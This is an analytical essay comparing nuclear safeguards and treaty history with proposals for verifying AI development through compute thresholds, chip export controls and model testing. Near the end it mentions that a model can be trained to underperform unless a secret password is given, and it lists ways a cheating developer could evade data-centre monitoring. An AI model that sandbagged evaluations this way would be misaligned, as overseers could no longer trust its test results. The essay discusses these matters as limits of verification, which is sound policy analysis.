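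A worked example shows how many chips this involves. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then a training run at the threshold takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer could do this with 29,000 chips in 100 days. An installation that large would be expensive and difficult to hide.

But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, then after *t* months the same 100-day run takes

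29,000 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) chips.

If the requirement halves every eight months, it halves three times in two years, and about 3,600 chips are enough. The developer then uses 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, and no longer has to tell anyone. This result is sensitive to the assumed eight months. If halving takes a year, the developer needs about 7,200 chips after two years, and if it takes four months, only about 450. The calculation also leaves out improvements in the chips themselves, which would lower all these chip counts further.

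The number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability depends on what researchers have discovered so far, whereas the work needed to enrich uranium follows from a fixed formula. Producing a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, using Holdren's figure of 202 per kilogram. Engineers can build centrifuges that do this work faster or more cheaply, just as they can build faster chips, but the number of units does not change over time for a given feed and a given amount of uranium-235 left in the waste.

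Regulators can revise the threshold, but the right direction depends on its purpose. Belfield expects it to rise as training runs grow, so that it still covers only a handful of frontier models. Al Ramiah and colleagues are worried about better algorithms, which would require it to fall. Both are right, because they want the threshold for different purposes. A threshold for monitoring the leading companies should rise with the frontier, while one meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of circulation has to fall as that ability takes less compute to develop, covering ever smaller developers and eventually anyone with a modest cluster. The significant quantity serves the second purpose, and it works because the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb stays the same.

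The same distinction weakens one of Belfield's better arguments. He notes that chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within a few years or even months, so buyers have to keep buying and suppliers keep their leverage. That holds for a country trying to stay at the frontier, but one that wants only to reach a fixed level of ability can keep its old chips, which better algorithms will make more useful every year.

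As a partial remedy, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly test new models on a broad range of tasks and lower the threshold whenever one matches an earlier model with less compute. The EU is partly equipped to do this, since the European Commission can change the threshold in the AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. But the panel could measure an efficiency gain only after someone had achieved it, so the threshold would always be somewhat out of date. Updating it would also require tests of ability, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

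Regulators could instead limit the size of a computing cluster, and some proposals would set the limit at 10^20 operations per second. That is too high to enforce a training threshold of 10^26 operations. The 29,000 chips in the example deliver about 1.2 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so their owner could stay well below the cluster limit and still finish the run in 100 days.

### Renting instead of buying

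A state that wants a bomb must possess the uranium, but an AI developer can use chips that it doesn't own and that are in another country. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could rent them in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, issued a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

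The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. This limit applies to the combined total of data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work between linked buildings. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

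A limit of twelve million units is small by frontier standards. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covered chips such as Nvidia's H200, which rate below 21,000 units each, so the new limit equals at least about 570 chips of that class. Even 1,000 chips of the speed assumed in the example above would need nearly eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The limit is therefore much stricter than a rule against frontier training would need to be, which leaves a margin for better algorithms. If the compute needed halved every eight months, then after two years those 1,000 chips could produce an equally good model in about a year.

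The United States has been less consistent about chips than the IAEA has been about plutonium. The January rule made it easier to sell H200-class chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, BIS had a year earlier let exporters send any one customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, because it judged that so little compute posed no significant risk to national security. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one is an annual allowance for purchases and the other is a limit on rented capacity. But both reflect judgements about how much of a lead the United States wants and what its companies may lose in sales, and these judgements change with politics.

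The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, is already under scrutiny. Some of those chips may have ended up in China, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

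A government can therefore control access to chips across borders, and even the use of chips that have already been exported. This still differs from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which dozens of governments agreed on guidelines that they apply to buyers in general. Under those guidelines, a buyer who accepts safeguards can usually trade. The United States wrote the chip rule alone, and a Chinese company cannot qualify by submitting to inspection. Belfield's agreement would at least offer that option.

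### When the weights are already public

Training AI takes buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which inspectors could measure. Belfield expects that the largest runs could need five gigawatts by 2030, as much as a city of a million people. Afina and Lewis objected in 2023 that AI is software and leaves inspectors nothing to measure, an objection that is much stronger once training is over. Bomb designs are intangible too, but a thief who steals one still needs plutonium, while someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product.

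Many developers publish their models' weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each open model, he counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. By his measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

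Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions had stayed private, which suggests that public tests overstate how well open models perform. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score with private models long before they release anything. Open models are therefore probably more than three months behind the frontier, though a lag of a year would be surprising.

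If a frontier model turned out to have a dangerous ability, governments might have only a few months before a comparable model was available to anyone, permanently and without a licence. That is very little time for arms control. This is no longer hypothetical for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

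Chip controls can still help with open-weight models, because training one near the frontier takes a large cluster, and the company that owns the cluster is easy to identify. A government could require that company to test the model before publishing it, or refuse permission to publish. The government would have to act before release, because a published model is too easily copied to be recalled. Distillation makes this approach less effective, since a student model could fall below any compute threshold.

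The United States has so far chosen not to use that opening. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. The government never enforced these controls, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished the category. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the government also considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. American policy now relies almost entirely on controlling hardware, which is like restricting exports of centrifuges but not of the enriched uranium they produce.

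### One technology with many uses

The critics in AI Frontiers also object that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, and that most of its uses are in business. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so the world could restrict nuclear technology without giving up too much. Restricting AI would mean giving up far more. They add that even an old atomic bomb changes a country's position as soon as the country has it, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as its quality improves.

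The second objection explains why compute thresholds feel arbitrary. Below a certain amount of plutonium there is no explosion, but a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly safer than one trained with 10^26. The critics concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the bomb. Without superintelligence, they think, a country could get most of what it wants for its businesses and much of its military from slightly older open models, and would have little reason to hoard restricted chips. The short lag of open-weight models supports this view. The argument is weaker for someone who fears only the most capable models, because those still need the chips.

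Inspectors can tell roughly what a batch of uranium is for from its level of enrichment, but AI chips are general purpose and carry no such sign. The November rule, for example, exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Whether a customer qualifies depends on what it is computing, not on how many chips it has. A supplier cannot learn that from a sales record, so someone has to check what happens inside the data centre.

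## How nuclear inspection works and what could be inspected in AI

The IAEA inspects nuclear plants using a combination of bookkeeping, seals, site visits and chemical analysis, because a determined cheat could get around any one of them. An AI inspectorate could copy some of these methods almost unchanged. But several of the best ones work only because uranium and plutonium still exist after someone has handled them, whereas a computation doesn't persist after it runs.

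### Declarations, balances and seals

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material and give the agency the design of every plant that handles it. The plant's operator keeps the books, and national authorities send the figures to Vienna. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the basic document, the physical inventory listing. It gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of all the material in a plant or one zone of it, along with any changes since the last listing. Inspectors then check whether the figures balance:

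material unaccounted for = (opening stock + inputs) − (outputs + closing stock)

A vault that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150 should end it with 550. At plants that dissolve used fuel or press powder into pellets, the records never match the measured amount exactly, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. Inspectors at these plants check whether the gap is larger than measurement errors could explain.

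In a large plant the errors can explain a lot. Take a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to 1%. The uncertainty is

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg,

which is ten significant quantities, or roughly ten bombs' worth. If 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, and the agency wants a 95% chance of noticing a theft with only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the thief has to take about 3.3 standard deviations before the balance gives him away. That is 264 kilograms.

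Closing the books every month reduces the uncertainty to 6.7 kilograms, because only about 667 kilograms pass through in that time. But the agency could still reliably detect only a loss of about 22 kilograms. A thief could also take a little each month, and a badly calibrated instrument repeats its error every time, so the monthly errors don't simply cancel out. In 2003 Japan acknowledged a shortfall of 206 kilograms that had built up over about 25 years at its Tokai reprocessing plant. Officials later attributed most of it to plutonium in the waste and to radioactive decay. That left 59 kilograms unexplained, though there is no sign that anyone stole any of the plutonium.

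Seals and cameras make up for some of this weakness. Inspectors close containers, valves and doors with seals whose individual markings they have recorded, so that nobody can substitute a copy. Electronic seals also log each opening. Cameras in tamper-evident boxes film storage ponds and the routes a crane could use to remove a cask. If the seals are intact and the pictures show no movement, inspectors can rely on last year's measurement. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and if it is lost, inspectors have to measure everything again.

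### Visits, dust and wider access

During an inspection, staff count containers, weigh some of them, hold radiation detectors against others and send a few samples to a laboratory near Vienna. They rarely check everything. The number of containers they need to check is approximately

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)),

where N is the number of containers, d is how many a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity, and β is the chance of missing the theft that the agency will accept. For 400 containers of 2 kilograms of plutonium each, the thief has to empty four. If the agency accepts a 10% chance of missing him, inspectors must check 175 containers, nearly half the store. A thief who takes a little from every container can fool a quick check, so inspectors also measure some containers very precisely.

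Environmental sampling can reveal undeclared nuclear activity. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single dust particles to find out whether anyone enriched uranium there, and to roughly what level. The particles can remain for many years, even after a clean-up.

For a long time, inspectors went mainly to places that the state had declared. The Additional Protocol of 1997, now in force in more than 140 states, gives them wider access. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, and in some circumstances other places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The NPT does not oblige any state to sign the protocol.

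Analysts in Vienna compare what the state reported with what inspectors found and with other information, including news, satellite images and tips from other governments. Krawec thinks this cross-checking is what makes the system work. A state would find it hard to forge accounts that also agree with the dust samples and satellite images.

### What inspectors found, and what governments did about it

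The protocol was a response to Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and found its declared fuel in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same centre and at secret sites elsewhere. The agency learned the extent of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council forced it to accept wider inspections. Inspectors then spent several years dismantling the programme. In early 2003 they reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and found no revived programme.

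North Korea is the best case for the IAEA's own methods. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Chemical analysis of samples from the plant contradicted this. It pointed to several operations over several years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's 35-state Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the plant under IAEA monitoring from 1994. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

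Israeli bombers destroyed a building near Deir El-Zor, Syria, in 2007. IAEA inspectors did not reach the site until the following year, after Syria had cleared it, but they still found particles of processed uranium. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the Council did nothing. The case moved only after President Bashar al-Assad fell. In August 2026 the new authorities took inspectors to a second site and to Deir El-Zor, where the old government had secretly built a nearly complete reactor, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*. The agency declared all its outstanding questions resolved, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports, and the board closed the case on 9 September. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, presented this as a success for multilateral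 action in Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). It was a success, but it came fifteen years after the board reported Syria to the Council and took a change of government.

Iran's case shows nearly everything that can happen after inspectors find a violation. Iranian whistleblowers exposed a secret programme in the early 2000s, inspectors confirmed violations, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Sanctions followed. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

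In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, for not cooperating with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran denies ever seeking a bomb. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote, and the United States joined in. An Iranian law suspending inspectors' access took effect on 2 July, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2025).

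In September 2025 the IAEA (2025) announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections, and two months later it reported that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites. The agency withdrew them after a new war began on 28 February 2026. On 14 September, Grossi said his staff had carried out no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power reactor in June, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Inspectors were at Bushehr again that week. In November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Bushehr was still the only site they had seen in the latest quarter.

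Bushehr matters least, because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. The agency worries most about the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that Iran had before the strikes. This stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should verify such material every month but have not done so since June 2025. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. Satellite images help only a little. They have shown construction at another Iranian site, Pickaxe Mountain, but no inspector has been inside its tunnels, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

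The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) recounts that the board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council several times over more than a year, hoping that Iran would cooperate. On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran. Russia and China voted against and can veto any penalty, so action by the Council is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. In November Iran added that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks.

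*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) draws three lessons from the earlier Iranian dispute and from accusations that Syria and Russia used chemical weapons. Wasil argues that international inspectors are good at establishing facts that other countries trust, but they cannot punish anyone, so enforcement depends on what the major powers want. For example, Russia protected Syria from the Security Council, and a change of president in Washington was enough to undermine the Iranian deal. He also thinks constant compliance is an unrealistic expectation, because compliance rises and falls with governments' attitudes and incentives.

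The events of 2026 support Wasil on enforcement, but he slightly overrates verification. Only North Korea was caught mainly by the agency's own measurements, while outsiders or a lost war exposed Iraq, Syria and Iran. Inspectors have been much better at confirming suspicions than at raising them. Iran also shows that military action to stop a programme can keep inspectors from tracking nuclear material, a problem Wasil could not have seen in 2024. Since the strikes wrecked the enrichment plants, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the uranium is.

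Wasil still wants inspections for AI, partly because he doesn't need them to last forever. He would ban the most dangerous research outside a joint international laboratory, and inspectors would only have to maintain the ban until the laboratory worked out how to build superintelligence safely. He suggests the laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do this. By that standard, even the eight-year North Korean freeze had some value. Eight years of chip limits would be less valuable, because better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips a cheater needs.

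### Krawec's three tools

Krawec asks whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses could have a counterpart in AI, how hard it would be to build, who would have to cooperate and how soon it could start. She avoids the question of whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She discusses three of the tools at length.

She rates a database of public information as the most feasible option. The agency's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and ranks their relevance for analysts, who correct its mistakes. An AI version could track model releases, patents, leaks and chip shipments. Most of this material is already public but scattered, and independent researchers could start collecting it without anyone's permission. A developer could defeat the database by keeping quiet, but it may still be more useful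 than it first seems, because insiders and outsiders exposed several of the nuclear cheats, and such leaks are more useful when someone already keeps records to check them against.

Voluntary reporting gets a middling rating. Some states tell the agency more than they have to, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly when the rules require only annual reports. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and testing. Krawec would add incident reports, known misuse, summaries of compute use and detailed results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She expects companies to agree, partly to head off legislation. But each company decides what to report, and it may publish nothing about a model it uses only internally.

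The third tool is a counterpart to the inventory listing. Data centre operators would confidentially declare every chip, server, storage unit, network device and cooling system to a central authority. They presumably keep such lists already. Krawec rates this as the least feasible of the three tools because no authority has the power to demand the lists. An operator could also cheat by leaving out a whole building or listing working chips as broken. Her ratings reflect how soon each tool could start, and the tools that could start sooner would generally prove less. For example, a database of press releases could be running within a year, but it would not show that a company had kept a promise.

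The agency's physical methods are harder to carry over:

| Nuclear method | Counterpart in a data centre | What exists now | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Hardware that lets chips connect only to a fixed group, with seals on the network cabinets | Mostly proposals | A large job split into pieces that fit the permitted groups |
| Cameras | Meters on power use and network traffic | Operators' own monitoring | Forbidden work that looks like ordinary work |
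| Inspections | Random checks of serial numbers and of training records | Commercial audits | A second run that appears in no record |
| Environmental sampling | Heat and electricity use, visible only while the chips are running | Satellite images, utility bills | Nearly everything, once the run is over |
| Additional Protocol | Short-notice visits to undeclared buildings | No international right of access | Weights moved or deleted before the visit |

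Environmental sampling is the nuclear inspection tool whose loss would matter most in AI. Uranium dust may have preserved evidence of Iranian work from before 2003, but a building where a model was trained holds no trace of it once the disks are wiped. Short-notice inspections would also be much less useful. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move to another country in about 13 minutes. Even the surprise visits that chemical weapons inspectors can launch within 12 hours would be far too slow.

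### Checking where the chips are

An AI agreement might require checks on where the chips are, what they compute and what the resulting model can do. Location is the easiest to check, and in one respect it is easier than counting plutonium. If a data centre declared 100,000 chips, inspectors might want a 90% chance of noticing that 3,600 were missing. After two years of better algorithms, that many chips could be enough to match what was once a frontier-sized training run. The formula used for plutonium containers gives a sample of only 64 chips. The sample can be this small because a dangerous diversion would involve thousands of chips, so a random sample is very likely to include at least one that is missing. The inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and make sure that the serial numbers belonged to working hardware.

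Chips could also report their own location. An inspector's computer sends a random number, the chip signs it with a stored secret key, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A cheat could still extract the key and put it in another device, or unplug the chip and report it dead.

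None of this would find an undeclared data centre, and hidden sites were the main problem in the nuclear cases too. The largest AI sites are easy to see, but 3,600 chips, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts each with their servers and cooling, need only about 5 megawatts, which would not be unusual for a factory. Krawec suggests research into using radar and thermal imagery to assess data centres. To find small sites, inspectors would also need chip sales records, just as they need sales records for centrifuge parts, and these records are less reliable when smuggling is poorly controlled.

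### Checking what the chips compute

Knowing that the chips are in the right building does not reveal what they are doing. An inspector could try the accounting equation again, with chip time in place of plutonium. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, their capacity over a year is

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP.

If the operator's records account for all but 1% of this computation, about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP are missing, an eighth of the common 10^26 threshold. After two years of better algorithms, that could be enough to train a model that once took the full 10^26. An uncertainty of 1% is also optimistic, because chips wait for data, break down and stand idle. An uncertainty of 10% would be enough to hide a training run above the threshold.

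For computing, the equation also lacks a closing stock. Plutonium that an operator leaves out of its records still exists, and an inspector may find it years later. An hour of chip time leaves nothing to measure afterward, so inspectors have to check the computation while it runs or rely on records that were protected during the run.

Inspectors can check training records by repeating some of the work. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and code, and inspectors pick a few intervals at random, rerun them and compare the results with the record. If a tenth of the intervals are false, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. The method tests only the runs that the developer discloses, and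 companies would have to show inspectors some of their most valuable secrets.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would rather build the limits into the hardware. They propose caps on how many operations a chip can perform, licences that a chip needs to keep running, and fixed groups of chips that cannot link up with others. Unlike a seal, these limits would prevent a violation instead of recording it. They concede some of this hardware is not ready to deploy. Chips already sold without such features would remain a problem for years.

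Meters on power and network traffic could help with those older chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results and pause together, which produces a different pattern than when they answer customers' questions. But the difference is shrinking, because much of post-training now consists of having the model attempt problems repeatedly, which produces meter readings fairly similar to those from serving customers.

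### Checking what a model can do

Measuring the enrichment of a uranium sample puts an upper limit on how dangerous the material is. Fuel enriched to 4.5% cannot produce a nuclear explosion, regardless of its owner's skill. Testing an AI model gives only a lower limit, because it shows what the testers were able to get the model to do. Someone with better prompts, additional training or more computing power may later get it to do more.

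Inspectors can at least confirm that they are testing the right model. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one of the weights changes, so an inspector can compare the hash of the tested model with that of the model in use. The hash gives no information about copies elsewhere. A developer could also cheat by training the model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password, as researchers have done in experiments. Nuclear inspection offers little help with this problem, and AI checks can borrow less from the IAEA the closer they come to the actual danger.

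In July 2026 Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States together. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The interview's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), translates as "Grossi came out against global control of artificial intelligence", which is stronger than the words quoted.

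AI's complexity is a good argument against inspecting everything about it, but a weaker one against counting chips, which doesn't require understanding an algorithm. The comparison with Rosatom is also awkward. Rosatom belongs to a government, and the IAEA can inspect private plants elsewhere because their governments have accepted safeguards on the operators' behalf. AI companies have no such obligation. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, much as the IAEA keeps inspectors at large reprocessing plants while they are running. But a company can withdraw that promise whenever it likes, while a plant operator can expel inspectors only if its government is prepared to break an international agreement, as Iran's was.

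## The treaty bargain from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States accept nuclear inspectors because they get something in return, and settling the terms took about a quarter of a century. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs if an international authority took over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union refused. In 1953 the United States made a smaller offer to share peaceful technology, which led to the IAEA. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, tied that technology to a promise not to build weapons. People who draft treaties for AI usually cite the NPT, but some of them are asking for something closer to the international control that the Soviet Union refused.

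### International ownership

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its nuclear expert, and the other three were business executives. In just over seven weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They assumed that no country could defend itself against atomic bombs or keep a monopoly on them.

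The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. They rejected a scheme in which each country would run its own plants, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. If countries could lawfully mine uranium and separate plutonium, inspectors would have to work out why they were doing so. Under the consultants' plan, anyone but the Authority who ran such a facility would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. "It is not the motive but the operation which is illegal," as they put it in a chapter reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

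Countries and companies could run research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually generate power, but they would need a licence and would lease fuel that the Authority had treated to make it harder to use in a bomb. The Authority would spread its own plants around the world so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory.

Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His one major change was to add enforcement, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The consultants had left it out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and certain, with no Security Council veto to protect a violator. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the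 Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought that left no time for a long debate.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only once the system of control was working. Other countries would give up their uranium and any bomb programme, and would have to let the Authority's geologists in from the start. The Soviet Union would also lose its veto on nuclear matters.

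### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. The United States was bringing its soldiers home from Europe, saw the Soviet troops there as a threat, and wouldn't give up the bomb without adequate international controls. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a way to keep the American monopoly.

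Neither side changed its position in the next six months. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the endorsement meaningless. The commission lasted until 1952, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026).

Boudreaux, one of the writers in Hatz's review, concludes that a plan for AI must not lock in one country's lead. That is sensible, but fairer terms might not have saved the 1946 plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in August 1945 he started a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification.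 This looks more like an attempt to win the argument than a change of mind. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. A country that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept even a generous offer from the leader, and Chinese AI companies are only months behind American ones.

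American support may have been shallow as well. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the diplomacy of 1944 to 1951, found that radical plans for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical", according to their summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Politicians' and executives' support for a global AI agency may be similarly shallow, since nobody has yet asked them to obey one.

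### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed an easier step in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. Governments approved the statute of this agency, the IAEA, in October 1956, and it came into being in July 1957.

The statute, in the passage Belfield quotes, commits the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. The second duty covered the help a country received through the agency, not everything nuclear the country owned, and no country had to give up its weapons. The first safeguards rules applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. Countries would own the plants and inspectors would watch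 them, an arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had said could not work.

Critics have long charged that Atoms for Peace helped to spread the bomb. India is their best example. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, and India had promised to use both peacefully. The United States also supplied Iran's first research reactor. Such programmes trained scientists and engineers, and much of what they learned was useful for weapons.

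Defenders of the assistance argue that nuclear knowledge was spreading anyway. The Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs before Eisenhower spoke, and a country that could not buy an American reactor might have bought one elsewhere with fewer conditions. The assistance almost certainly made India's route to a bomb easier, but it also gave suppliers some leverage and got countries used to inspectors. Nobody knows whether there would be fewer nuclear states today without it. The clearest mistake was that suppliers shipped reactors for years before anyone required buyers to put all their nuclear material under inspection.

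### What the NPT exchanged

By the mid-1960s the superpowers were in what Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation* calls a "tacit partnership" to stop the bomb from spreading. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967, and its terms are these:

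- The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to get them.
- Everyone else promises not to acquire them and accepts IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.
- All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and exporters may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without the bomb only under safeguards.
- All members, including the five, promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

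The treaty's obligations are lopsided. Inspectors can check whether a country like Sweden has kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline, and no one inspects compliance with it. Any member may also leave with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in 2003. Even so, the treaty has 191 parties, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

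Access to technology, such as free reactors, probably doesn't fully explain why so many countries signed. Many American allies already relied on the United States to protect them. A country that gave up the bomb also gained if its neighbours did the same, and the nuclear powers didn't have to give up anything to provide that benefit. A similar deal for AI would need an equivalent to these other incentives.

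Negotiating and ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about five years, and the IAEA did not agree its standard terms for inspecting all of a state's nuclear material until the early 1970s. In November 2026, Guterres asked for an AI framework within a year. That would require much faster work, unless the framework turns out to be much weaker than a treaty.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

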